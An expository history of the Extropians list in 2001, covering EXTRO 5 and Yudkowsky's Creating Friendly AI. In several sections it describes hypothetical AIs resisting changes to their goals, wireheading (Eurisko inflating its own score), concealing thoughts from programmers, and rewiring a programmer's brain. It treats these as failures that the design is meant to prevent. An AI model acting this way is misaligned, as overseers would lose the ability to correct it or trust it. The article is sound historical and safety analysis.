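# The Extropians mailing list in 2001: EXTRO 5, Creating Friendly AI and the arguments after September 11

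## The Extropians list and the EXTRO 5 conference, January to June 2001

The Extropians list was the email forum of the Extropy Institute, a small Californian non-profit for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, especially ageing and death. Subscribers argued about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and politics, sending more than forty messages a day on average. In 2001 they met in San Jose for the EXTRO 5 conference, argued over Eliezer Yudkowsky's book-length plan for building an AI that would be benevolent toward humans, and quarrelled after September 11 over war and the powers of the state.

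### Extropy, the Singularity and Bill Joy

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and a fellow graduate student who signed himself T.O. Morrow started a journal called Extropy in 1988. The list followed in 1991 and the institute in 1992, according to the sociologist James Hughes (2002) in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defined "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement."

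The Principles were the nearest thing extropians had to a creed, and More kept rewriting them. In version 2.6, which More (1996) posted to the list as *The Extropian Principles*, the fifth principle was "Spontaneous Order." In it, More held up the free market as the model for society and looked forward to a time when power shared among autonomous agents would replace even democracy. He dropped the principle in 1998, explaining on October 11 that he still thought markets were usually the best way of organizing things but no longer wanted to make that an essential part of the Principles. One subscriber had proposed an economy without money, and More wanted the Principles to leave room for it if anyone could make it work. Ten days later he announced that "Open Society" had replaced the old principle. The new text favored free speech, experiment and the rule of law, and ruled out theocracies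 and authoritarian or totalitarian systems. More's messages date this revision to 1998, although Hughes dates it to 2000. So by 2001 an extropian did not have to be a libertarian, though most still were.

Version 2.6 also mentioned the Singularity, a time of such rapid change that "we cannot accurately foresee life beyond that horizon." More attributed the expectation only to "some of us," and the matching passage of version 3.0 leaves it out. Hughes traces the idea to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who meant the arrival of artificial minds smarter than ours. The idea was still current among the members. In a poll of extropians in early 2002, the average guess for the year of the next great upheaval was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

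One route to the Singularity was a seed AI, a program designed to improve its own design repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. If each round made the next one quicker, the program might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in very little time, which is called a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a hard takeoff. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, seemed to him to be picturing something slower, an AI that would gain intelligence gradually while still working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2000 that he hoped to change Goertzel's mind about a hard takeoff, or failing that to get him to agree that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario." The fallback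 is the stronger argument because it holds even if a hard takeoff is unlikely, as long as the precautions are a small burden compared with the consequences of being wrong.

The extropians' opponent at the time was Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In his Wired magazine essay *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies. His argument was harder for extropians to dismiss than ordinary technophobia because he accepted much of their forecast but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

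### How the list survives

Anyone can still read the list's archive. In July 1996 More told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in an archive, so the first five years or so are probably missing. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, hosts an index, and the raw data can be downloaded as a single file. Both are hard to navigate. In March 2026 a programmer used the AI model Claude to build a searchable version, which Boyd Kane (2026) described in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. It started with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Readers can follow a thread, see everything one person wrote, filter by keyword, or look for a dead link's copy in the Wayback Machine. A map also places messages on similar subjects near each other.

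Adrian Tymes, a veteran of the old list, then pointed out that the forum had continued under a new name after technical problems. Kane added those messages, which brought the total to 256,000 over twenty years. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) covered an online debate about AI between More, Yudkowsky, the artist Natasha Vita-More and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, all of whom had taken part in EXTRO 5.

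The email archive is much less helpful for the conference itself, because few people wrote up what was said there.

### Planning EXTRO 5

More's first idea had been a retreat. In a November 2000 message titled *AI safeguards*, he told the list about plans to hold one early the next year, probably in Las Vegas. It would cover the pace of AI development, whether safeguards were feasible, and how two views of the future compared. In the roboticist Hans Moravec's view, the machines run away from us, and in Kurzweil's, we merge with them. More wanted to discuss how to bring humans and their technology together to make the runaway outcome less likely.

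By February the retreat had been postponed until later in the year, and a conference would come first. E. Shaun Russell, the institute's operations officer, posted the details on February 12, 2001, with a statement by More as conference chair. It would be a "solution-oriented conference," with two or more thinkers addressing an issue together in each session, rather than relying mainly on solo speakers. The audience would join in, and everyone would try to reach "useful, actionable conclusions." Tickets cost $350 before April, or $295 for members, and covered the Saturday banquet.

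There were four themes:

- machine intelligence, under the heading "Threat or Opportunity?"
- the information economy
- the information explosion, which took in online identity and security
- resistance to life extension and human augmentation

Under the machine intelligence heading, the February plan had one session on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" and another on "Achieving Super-Intelligence." By mid-March the second had become "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence?" The new session was about whether people could keep up with AIs by integrating with technology, and the agenda no longer covered how to build a superintelligence.

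In a press release of May 13, More promised a response to "influential figures who oppose the development of powerful new technologies," naming Joy first and Prince Charles soon after. Extropy Institute's retrospective page, *Extro Conferences*, describes the meeting as part of a strategy for a "cultural counter-offensive."

The final program was more conventional than More's plan. It had three addresses, nine talks listed under individual names, and four panels, though the organizers grouped at least some of the talks into joint sessions. The five sponsors included KurzweilAI.net; More's employer, ManyWorlds; and the Singularity Institute, whose research fellow would sit on the panel about the institute's own subject.

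### Kurzweil's answer to Joy

The conference ran from June 15 to 17 at the San Jose Hilton. The fullest eyewitness account is *Live from Extro-5*, written for Reason by its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey. Bailey, a sympathetic witness who sat on the closing panel, put attendance at about 150. On June 19, More passed on a first estimate of 180 to the list, correcting two members who had thought it was nearer 100.

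Kurzweil spoke on the first day, previewing his next book, *The Singularity Is Near*. More had announced the session in April as a two-and-a-half-hour video conference on Friday afternoon that people could send questions to in advance. Bailey describes it as a speech on Friday night and does not mention a video link. Kurzweil predicted that by 2020 enough computing power to emulate a human brain would cost about $1,000. He expected tiny devices in the bloodstream to scan living brains in detail by 2030. By 2040, he predicted, the nonbiological part of a person's thinking would so far outweigh the biological part that the biological part would hardly matter.

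Kurzweil also argued against relinquishment. He said Joy wanted to keep the good technologies and drop the dangerous ones, but "they are the same ones," since the tools that could cure cancers could also make pathogens for biological warfare. He thought it better to develop defenses. Experts had once predicted that computer viruses would make networked computing impossible, he said, but antivirus software had reduced them to a nuisance. He expected people to try much harder to defend themselves against a technology that might kill them.

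The first half of this argument is a real problem for Joy, because people can't give up a dangerous technology and keep its benefits if both come from the same laboratory. The second half is weaker. People can restore an infected computer from a backup, and the next version of the antivirus program will catch what the last one missed, but the first victims of an engineered disease get no second chance. Trying harder helps only if there is time between the first attack and the last, and a hard takeoff might not leave any.

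### "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence"

More had thought of this panel as an answer to Joy too. In his message of March 15, he summed up its topics as "Can we constrain future AIs?" and "Why relinquishment cannot work."

In the same message, More asked members for private feedback on possible speakers. Along with Yudkowsky and Sandberg, he listed Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the founders of AI as a field; the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland; the neuroscientist William Calvin; Kurzweil; Neil Jacobstein; and Robert Bradbury as a possible moderator. He warned that the list mixed people who had confirmed with people he had not yet contacted.

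The panel on Saturday, June 16, consisted of two of More's ten candidates, Yudkowsky and Sandberg, along with Michael Korns and John Smart, who had not been on his list. The famous outsiders he had listed were not on it, though Kurzweil had his own slot. It is not known whether the others declined or More never asked them. The panel therefore lacked the scientists and philosophers best placed to attack the idea of Friendly AI from outside the movement.

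Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his account of how to design a benevolent AI, is dated June 15, the day the conference opened. The only known report of the panel discussion is one paragraph by Bailey. He quoted Sandberg's definition of friendliness as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human harming actions." He added that the panelists discussed specific design features that they thought would help, and that the Singularity Institute had drawn up guidelines. Bailey wrote that superhuman AI should arrive within four decades, so "let's hope they've got it right." He attributed no remarks to Yudkowsky, Korns or Smart and reported no objections from the audience.

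Sandberg's definition clearly covers what a machine does but not what it wants. It also doesn't specify what a friendly machine should do when an action helps some people and harms others, as most large-scale actions do. Somebody in the room may have raised this. John Grigg, an attendee who thanked the organizers on June 21, was looking forward to reading the transcripts, but none seem to have been published.

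### "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence?"

More had drawn up an equally ambitious list of fourteen candidates for the second panel, including Vinge, Dennett, the computer designer Danny Hillis and Doug Lenat, who had spent years building a database of common sense for machines. Only Sandberg from that list ended up on stage. He was joined by the software developer and novelist Marc Stiegler, the AI developer Peter Voss, and More himself.

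The subject was an old favorite. At the 1997 conference Voss had been on a panel called "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?" with Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson. (The Extropy Institute page has the "Convergent or Divergent" panel, with the same four speakers, under the 1999 conference as well. That looks like a copying slip, since More was still looking for speakers in March 2001.)

Bailey summarizes the argument as one between a hard and a soft takeoff. In the hard version, a single independent computer improves itself at an exponential rate and passes human intelligence very quickly. In the soft version, superhuman intelligence grows out of many systems that people have built over the years to enhance themselves, and it fits into what already exists. Bailey does not say which panelist held which view. More's leaning is clear from his message of November 2000, in which he treated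 convergence as something to work for because it would make a runaway less likely. The only remark from Stiegler is a joke that he would know a system was superintelligent when it was strong enough to teach California's politicians about supply and demand, though he doubted that any intelligence would be that strong. California was then in an electricity crisis.

Bailey's choice combines two separate questions, how fast machine intelligence will rise and whether it will rise inside us and our institutions or in a separate machine. Goertzel's picture, as Yudkowsky had reported it the previous autumn, fits neither option. In it, a distinct AI with its own mind develops slowly and has to earn its place in a human economy for some time.

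The distinction matters for the other panel's subject. If the rise is fast and happens in one machine, nearly everything depends on how its designers built it, and they have to solve the problem of friendliness before anyone switches it on. A slow rise in a separate machine would still require a good design, but people could watch it, find mistakes and correct them. If superintelligence emerges from enhanced humans, the goals of the people enhanced first are a bigger concern than the goals of a program. More's policy of convergence still faces this last difficulty, because people would have to decide whether to trust the machine's owners rather than the machine itself.

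### The Progress Action Coalition

On the last panel, about how to deal with "bioconservatives and technophobes," Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, which would bring together groups in favor of rapid technological progress. It was the only new organization to come out of the weekend, and it had nothing to do with superintelligence. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites*, Amara Angelica's (2001) report for KurzweilAI.net, listed Pro-Act's intended opponents as Joy, Greenpeace, the Green party, the activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation, and the people then protesting at a biotechnology convention in San Diego.

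The extropians disagreed about how to talk to people who opposed the technologies. Bradbury told the meeting that these opponents had "the blood of billions of people" on their hands, and the audience applauded. Greg Burch, a Houston lawyer and the institute's vice president, thought direct conflict was unavoidable because limits imposed in the name of religion or the collective were incompatible with individual autonomy. Vita-More was milder, telling Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were "valid to a degree" and that both sides could agree on wanting to extend and improve life. According to Grigg's message of June 27, the novelist Greg Bear repeatedly urged the audience to worry less about winning arguments in the media and more about coming across as nice people.

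When Bailey asked how many in the audience had heard of the precautionary principle, a central idea of the movement they were about to oppose, fewer than ten people raised their hands. He then explained it as a demand that regulators certify every new technology as safe and "socially necessary" before it reaches the market. That is much stronger than the wording he cited at the conference, which, as Angelica quoted it, calls for precautions when an activity threatens harm, even if the science is not yet settled. Anyone who relied on Bailey's explanation would have been poorly prepared to argue with a careful defender of the principle.

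Vita-More's June 27 announcement about Pro-Act named More, Burch, Russell and the security consultant Harvey Newstrom as her partners and described the group as "a conduit of information and exchange." Its first project would be a moderated email forum. The next day Samantha Atkins, replying to a different message on the list, asked what exactly the plan was, who was in charge, and whether the group needed help. She had seen little more than a one-page website without links.

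The announcement of the 27th settled who was in charge, but an email forum was not much of a plan for taking on Greenpeace. Pro-Act was not really one of the "actionable conclusions" that More had wanted the sessions to produce, since its founders had secured its web site in April, two months before the San Jose conference. In March 2002 Hughes reported that the group was "still being established." He thought that its backers' scientific and cultural contacts could give it real political weight, but that fighting bills against cloning or stem cell research would drag the extropians into party politics and force them to face how much the science they loved depended on the state.

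## What Creating Friendly AI proposed

Sandberg's definition of friendliness at EXTRO 5 is almost word for word the one near the start of *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI), which Yudkowsky launched the day the conference opened. Most of the book is about what a Friendly AI would have to want, and how its makers could get it to accept correction if they had given it the wrong goal.

### From subpaper to book

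On November 6, 2000, in the list's discussion of AI safeguards, Yudkowsky admitted to a subscriber called Spike that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the problem, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. On that assumption, a builder can mostly leave ethics to the machine, since a mind clever enough to work out physics could presumably work out right and wrong too. He said he had got over this and could now phrase everything in terms of cause and effect.

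By then Yudkowsky had spent about two months on what he had meant to be a small part of a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI." On April 18, he announced a 740K draft, more than twice the length of the rest of that paper (360K), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He asked readers to check its list of frequently asked questions before sending objections, because he had already heard quite a few. A short introduction from the Singularity Institute, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on KurzweilAI.net on May 3. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* came out on June 15 with an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

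*Creating Friendly AI* used "volition-based Friendliness" as a working assumption, under which the AI should fulfill people's requests, avoid causing them pain, death or alteration against their will, and try to prevent such things when it saw them happening. Yudkowsky did not try to list every good and bad action, and he thought programmers were nearly certain to get some of this wrong. He therefore considered it more important to build an AI that wanted to learn what Friendliness was and could recover from their mistakes.

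Yudkowsky also designed for the worst case. He assumed that there would be a hard takeoff, that the AI could rewrite every part of itself, and that there would be no second chance after a serious error. He was cautious in the way of an engineer who designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected number of drivers, most of them in heavy trucks, rather than an accountant who plans for half the expected number.

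### Selfishness and rebellion

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined someone punching a young AI in the nose. A human's fists would clench before he had thought about it, because among our ancestors hitting back discouraged the next punch. The AI, which has no such reflex, notes that a fist hit its nose and decides to stand somewhere else next time. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was aiming at it in particular, and that retaliation changes how people behave later. Even then, it would hit back only if doing so served some other goal.

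He said the same of selfishness in general. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals centered on themselves. Programmers would not need to suppress selfishness in an AI, because nothing would have put it there. Our ancestors also evolved to resent low status and to overthrow the chief when they could, because they lived in tribes where rank helped decide who got food and mates.

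*Creating Friendly AI* argued that self-deception evolved in humans because it was useful. A would-be chief who sincerely overrates himself can make grand promises without lying, so he wins more support than a modest rival or a liar whom the tribe can see through. An AI without that evolutionary history would have no more reason to slant its beliefs in its own favor than in favor of any other creature.

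This is a good argument against the plots of films, but it only rules out self-preservation as an end in itself. An AI could still preserve itself in order to achieve some other goal. Yudkowsky recognized this and wrote about "convergent subgoals," which are useful for almost any purpose. They include becoming more capable, protecting one's present goals, and turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. An AI that cared only about moving traffic quickly might run over pedestrians without any malice.

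The argument also depends on how people build the AI. Yudkowsky opposed breeding AIs by imitating natural selection. He thought a superintelligence bred by rewarding programs for winning at chess would probably not be Friendly, though he didn't claim to know what it would be.

### A goal system with one source of value

A supergoal is a goal a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means. In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else, including self-improvement, has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to more Friendliness, and the less certain the prediction, the lower the value. If an outcome is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of causing it, the event is worth 12.29. If the AI no longer predicts that the event will lead to the outcome, the event is worth nothing.

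One of his examples is an AI whose goal is to make a loud noise. Watching a thunderstorm through a camera, it notices that noise follows flashes of light and becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. It can make a flash with a computer monitor, though doing so is slightly undesirable in itself. When it tries this and hears nothing, its confidence drops to about 17%. After a second failure, its confidence is about 1%, and another flash is no longer worth making. The AI has learned from failure without anything like pain or frustration. If its designers had let it value things merely because they were associated with its goal, it would have come to value flashes for themselves and kept making them even though they produced no noise.

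Yudkowsky used this structure to answer people who worried that a useful drive such as curiosity might grow until it replaced Friendliness. He argued that a subgoal could not raise its own priority, because the AI would judge any change to its goals by the supergoal and would reject one that put curiosity above Friendliness.

### Wireheading and the subgoal stomp

An AI "wireheads" when it tampers with its own measure of success and stops pursuing what it was supposed to achieve. This had already happened with Eurisko, a program Lenat had written that could modify its own rules. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. Lenat dealt with this by putting some code where the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought this would work early on but not for a mature seed AI, which had to be able to redesign all of itself.

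He relied instead on the AI judging possible futures by its current goals. If it imagines a future in which its success score is enormous but nobody is better off, it should recognize that future as a malfunction to avoid. This works only if the goal refers to the outside world, because an AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever its file on Friendliness contains can succeed by rewriting the file.

In a "subgoal stomp," the AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. For example, someone asks it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into a computer, killing everyone, including the person who asked. One possible cause is that the AI did not look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky proposed quick checks for this, such as counting how many grams of matter a plan would affect, so that the AI would know when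 to think harder about the consequences. The other possible cause is that the programmers made the proof itself the supergoal and left out their reasons for wanting it, which he considered sheer recklessness.

He expected ordinary mistakes of this kind to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent, and harmless ones to appear in the laboratory well before any disaster. But he described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which an error wrecks the goal system while the AI is too immature to catch it, and goes unnoticed until the AI is clever enough to hide it. In a hard takeoff, the harmless mistakes might not appear early enough to help.

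### Injunctions

Yudkowsky used the term "injunction" for a rule that applies even when a straightforward look at the situation suggests an exception. For example, some travelers always leave for the airport half an hour early, even when they see no reason to. They usually waste the time, but missing a flight is much worse, and they can't list everything that might delay them. Programmers could give a young AI injunctions against dangers it could not yet foresee.

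Creating Friendly AI defined an ethical injunction as a rule with no exceptions, because whoever has to follow it is more likely to break it wrongly than rightly. Humans need such rules because they are biased, and people who decide that the end justifies the means have a poor record of being right. An AI would need them because it is inexperienced. The paper's main example was a rule against an AI hiding its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI expects its programmers to panic and rewrite it when they find out what it is thinking, their panic is probably justified.

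The difficulty is deciding when the AI can drop the rule. A much wiser AI might have a good reason to conceal something, but a malfunctioning young one might wrongly decide that it was wise enough to do the same. Yudkowsky thought it was probably safe to let the AI drop the rule once it was well past human intelligence, because an AI without vanity would not be tempted to overrate itself. He conceded that an AI that had already stopped being Friendly might ignore its injunctions.

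They were therefore useful mainly while the AI was still willing to help its programmers guard against what it might become. The AI and its programmers could build a tamper-proof log that wrote out the AI's thoughts in readable form, so that any intention to hide something would be on record before the AI could act on it.

### A supergoal that can be mistaken

All these precautions protect whatever goal the programmers put in, even if it is wrong. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so refusing better serves its present goals.

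*What is Friendly AI?* gives the simpler example of an AI in a car factory whose fixed supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists having its goal changed, since an AI that wanted red cars would paint fewer green ones. It would also resist attempts to make its goals revisable, so the programmers need to do this before the AI can stop them.

Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics." The AI would aim at whatever Friendliness really is, and treat the description in its memory as an uncertain estimate. The programmers' statements would be evidence about Friendliness, just as a remark about the sky is evidence about the sky. Yudkowsky gave the list the same explanation in February 2002, when he called the current goal system a "probabilistic approximation" and said that without this feature goals would stay fixed forever, even when they were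 plainly wrong.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI is considering two hypotheses about its supergoal:

- A: Friendliness means doing exactly what people's words ask for (probability 0.9).
- B: Friendliness means doing what people intended by their words (probability 0.1).

A programmer looks at something it has done and says, "That isn't what I meant." Suppose the AI thinks he would say this with probability 0.5 if B is true, but only 0.05 if A is true, so that the remark is ten times likelier under B. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of B:

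(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

One remark has made B slightly more likely than A. A second, independent remark of the same strength would raise B's probability to about 0.92. An AI with a fixed goal in effect gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The AI can still learn that the programmer is unhappy, but that gives it no reason to change its goal.

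Programmers have far more authority in Yudkowsky's own example. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds. An action is Friendly in 90,000 of them and unFriendly in the other 10,000. The programmer calls it unFriendly in only 9 of the first group but in 9,000 of the second. When the AI hears the programmer call the action unFriendly, it raises the probability that this is true from 10% to 99.9%, because it believes the programmer hardly ever condemns a Friendly action.

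Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, then the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. If the AI shut the programmers out, it would lose the chance to learn where the description is wrong. But this reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain. At 99.9% certainty it has little left to learn, and even a small drawback to listening might outweigh the benefit.

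The illustration doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from. An AI using Bayes' theorem divides probability only among the hypotheses it has considered, so if A and B are both wrong, more evidence may just make it confident in whichever fits the evidence better.

A harder question is whose statements should count as evidence, and why. The AI's belief that its programmers are reliable comes, at first, from the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but did not think it fatal, because the AI could check their record. If they claimed 99% confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 turned out to be true, it would give less weight to their later statements. This works for facts the AI can observe, such as the color of the sky, but it can't observe Friendliness, and people who are reliable about facts may still be bad judges of right and wrong. Checking the programmers' record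 also gives the AI no reason to prefer their word to that of its owners, or of everyone else it might affect.

Yudkowsky recognized that there was a limit to how far the AI could trust its programmers. If it read about human nature and decided there was a 0.2% chance that the programmers were deluding themselves about everything, nothing they said could make it more than 99.8% confident of a claim. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might have to doubt nearly everything they had taught it. He therefore told programmers never to lie to the AI or exaggerate their confidence.

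He also warned against imitations of the design. A programmer might attach adjustable numbers to an AI's goals without making those goals refer to anything outside the AI. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. Such an AI would probably pursue whatever event adjusted the numbers. In one of the book's comic dialogues, an AI decides that its real supergoal must be its programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and prepares to rewire the programmer's brain.

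### Shapers and anchors

Yudkowsky expected that the AI would eventually want to know how the programmers arrived at their answers. He called the influences on a person's moral conclusions "shapers." A shaper may be a principle, such as equality, or something deeper, such as the feeling that nobody should treat people differently without a reason.

He imagined someone proposing that a Friendly AI give only half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most of us would say no at once because we can't see any reason for it. If the proposer replied that these people were responsible for 90% of all mime performances, that would be a reason, but it would depend on a factual claim we could check. An AI that had learned to require reasons could handle both this proposal and the same one about Q, while an AI that had learned only to treat people with P surnames equally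 would not know how to respond to the second.

Knowing about shapers would also let the AI correct its teachers. If a programmer called something moral because he had combined a sound principle with a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, fix the belief, and reach the conclusion he would have reached with the right facts. The AI would use "anchors" to find shapers that nobody had spelled out, by watching people and asking what caused their judgments. According to a later summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, these could include moral ideas that the programmers did not know they had.

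The AI would have to decide which shapers of human moral views to keep, since these also include rationalization and ideas that spread by appealing to hatred and fear. Yudkowsky wanted it to judge each part of its morality by the whole. He hoped that if it started out in favor of altruism and against rationalization, it would arrive at much the same morality whoever had programmed it, and so be "*the* Friendly AI" rather than one team's version.

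This is the most optimistic part of the design. Yudkowsky was right that moral arguments often depend on facts, and better information should settle some of them. But people who agree on the facts still disagree about, for example, how much liberty to give up for safety, and an AI that judges each part of its morality by the whole might confirm whatever balance it started with. Yudkowsky treated perfect agreement as an ideal and was prepared to accept "sufficient" convergence.

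### Causal validity

The last part of the architecture was meant to cover the possibility that the programmers were also wrong about the design itself, including the whole idea of shapers and anchors. Yudkowsky called it "causal rewrite semantics" in the April draft and "causal validity semantics" by June. The AI would see its goals, and the code behind them, as products of a history that could include mistakes. For example, it might have a certain goal because a programmer typed certain words while trying to achieve something. If a slip or a bad argument affected the result, the AI should not treat that result as binding.

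The simplest lesson in the Alignment Forum summary is a programmer correcting his own spelling. The AI has to understand that the second version overrides the first because both come from the same intention, but the second removes the mistake. In the most complex case, the AI might discover a flaw in the theory its makers had used and repair it by asking what they had been trying to do.

Causal validity semantics would not make the AI cautious. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an AI with these semantics readily agrees to revise its goals, but by then it has already turned the Midwest into copies of its programmer. It learns to check first only after he adds ethical injunctions, a better grasp of external reference, and practice on difficult cases. Knowing its own history also doesn't give an AI a neutral standard for telling a valid cause from a mistake. If it has misunderstood what its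 makers wanted, it may use the same misunderstanding to decide what needs repair.

### Policy

In the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky opposed regulation and relinquishment and favored "selective support," which means helping some lines of work ahead of others. His comparison of the technologies also serves as a reply to Joy. He thought AI was the only one of the feared technologies to which people could give a conscience. He argued that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology because it could help humanity handle nanotechnology safely, while nanotechnology was less likely to help anyone build a Friendly AI.

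Delay was also risky because it gave careless developers a better chance of building an AI before careful ones did. According to the Alignment Forum summary, faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force without really understanding it, but not easier to build a Friendly one.

That is a serious objection to relinquishing AI while computers keep improving. It is weaker if people also slow the growth of computing power, or spend the extra years working out the theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky also believed that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making the AI itself, so any serious project could do it. Nobody had done either, so this was a guess. *What is Friendly AI?* conceded that researchers could not yet say for certain that Friendly AI was possible.

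### The revisions of 2004 and 2006

Yudkowsky revised the book's account of Friendliness three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agreed. Volition-based Friendliness had started from what individuals actually ask for, while the new proposal started from what humanity would collectively want under those hypothetical conditions. It kept the idea, already present in the theory of shapers, that an AI should look past what people say to what they would say if they were better informed. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as an update to the definition of Friendliness, not as a new design for the goal system.

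On June 4, 2006, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, told several mailing lists, including the Extropians' successor list, that his draft chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" was the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to the chapter instead.

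## How extropians answered Friendly AI

Yudkowsky defended Friendly AI on the Extropians list months before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. His critics mostly argued about what a superintelligence might do to them rather than how he proposed to design one.

### Can anyone control a useful AI?

Eugene Leitl, who posted from a university address in Munich, thought an AI that people could control would be good for sorting trash, tidying the house and driving a car, but not much else. In January 2001 he concluded that "a useful AI is uncontrollable." Yudkowsky replied on January 24 that an uncontrollable mind could still be friendly. He said Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic without being docile or controllable.

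He was right that these are different properties, and his design relied on the difference. But it also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the makers of an uncontrollable AI get altruism slightly wrong, they can correct it only if its goals still favor being corrected.

Goertzel accepted that AIs would lack human aggression and jealousy, but he worried instead that they might lose interest in us. On January 28, in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), he told Yudkowsky that most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers, and that most AIs would probably prefer other AIs. Friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list."

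He also had indirect evidence from his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by copying them with random changes and keeping the best. He had found that the starting point hardly mattered, because the process drifted toward whatever outcomes it could reach from the most places. If indifference was easier to reach than friendliness, AIs that copied themselves imperfectly would become indifferent, however friendly the first ones were.

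Yudkowsky asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let its copies have different goals. Goertzel answered that an AI that wanted to improve itself might not be able to predict what a change would do, so it would try the change on a copy. He agreed that the first AIs to reproduce without help would probably make sure their offspring were Friendly, but he doubted that the 99th generation would still do so.

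Goertzel was treating Friendliness as one goal among many, which could gradually lose weight to the others. In Yudkowsky's design it was the only supergoal, so it had no competing supergoal to lose weight to. The point about copies is harder to answer. An AI that can't tell how a change will affect its intelligence may not be able to tell how the change will affect its goals either, and over enough generations, missing one bad copy that spreads is enough for Friendliness to fail.

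Leitl came back to the subject in April. He wrote that he didn't care what the AIs wanted, because evolution would soon make them big, fast and powerful, with agendas of their own. He compared building them to letting children play soccer on a minefield. He thought Joy was right about the danger, but he asked for a delay: "just hold the horses until we're ready."

Yudkowsky replied on April 30 that nobody could eliminate the risk of extinction, only minimize it, and that people who couldn't tolerate any such risk would choose badly. He gave an example with made-up numbers. One policy has a 1% chance of removing all risk and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk, perhaps because rogue groups go on developing the technology in secret. The other policy simply carries a 20% risk. The total risk under the first policy is

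0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4%

which is nearly three times as high as under the second.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on that 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the first policy is safer if its chance of success is above two in three. Leitl had also asked for a pause, which might be easier to arrange than a permanent ban and could lower the 20% figure if people used the time well. Yudkowsky said he had already explained in detail why slowing down increased the risk, and he wanted an equally detailed argument for the opposite, which Leitl had not given him.

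### Should the Singularity be slowed?

In May, Yudkowsky called the idea of a slow Singularity "silly," since it required an AI to reach human level and then stay there for fifty years. Samantha Atkins replied on May 28 that humankind would probably be much better off if the full Singularity did not arrive within a decade or two. She didn't believe anyone could build an AI both Friendly and wise in the time he had in mind. Even if someone could, she doubted that most people would be happy with the arrangement.

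In July, Yudkowsky told the novelist Damien Broderick that real AI was possible within ten years, given enough support, and that there was an excellent chance people would need it by then. He called himself a very nervous optimist.

Replying to Samantha Atkins on May 29, Yudkowsky mainly argued that an unFriendly AI would refuse to slow down while its programmers tinkered with it. A slow Singularity would therefore restrain only the AIs that were already safe. If all the Friendly ones agreed to wait, sooner or later someone would build an unFriendly one that wouldn't, and a smart Friendly AI might refuse to wait for that reason. He also thought that news of a deliberately slowed AI was bound to get out, and that politicians would then put off any decision forever.

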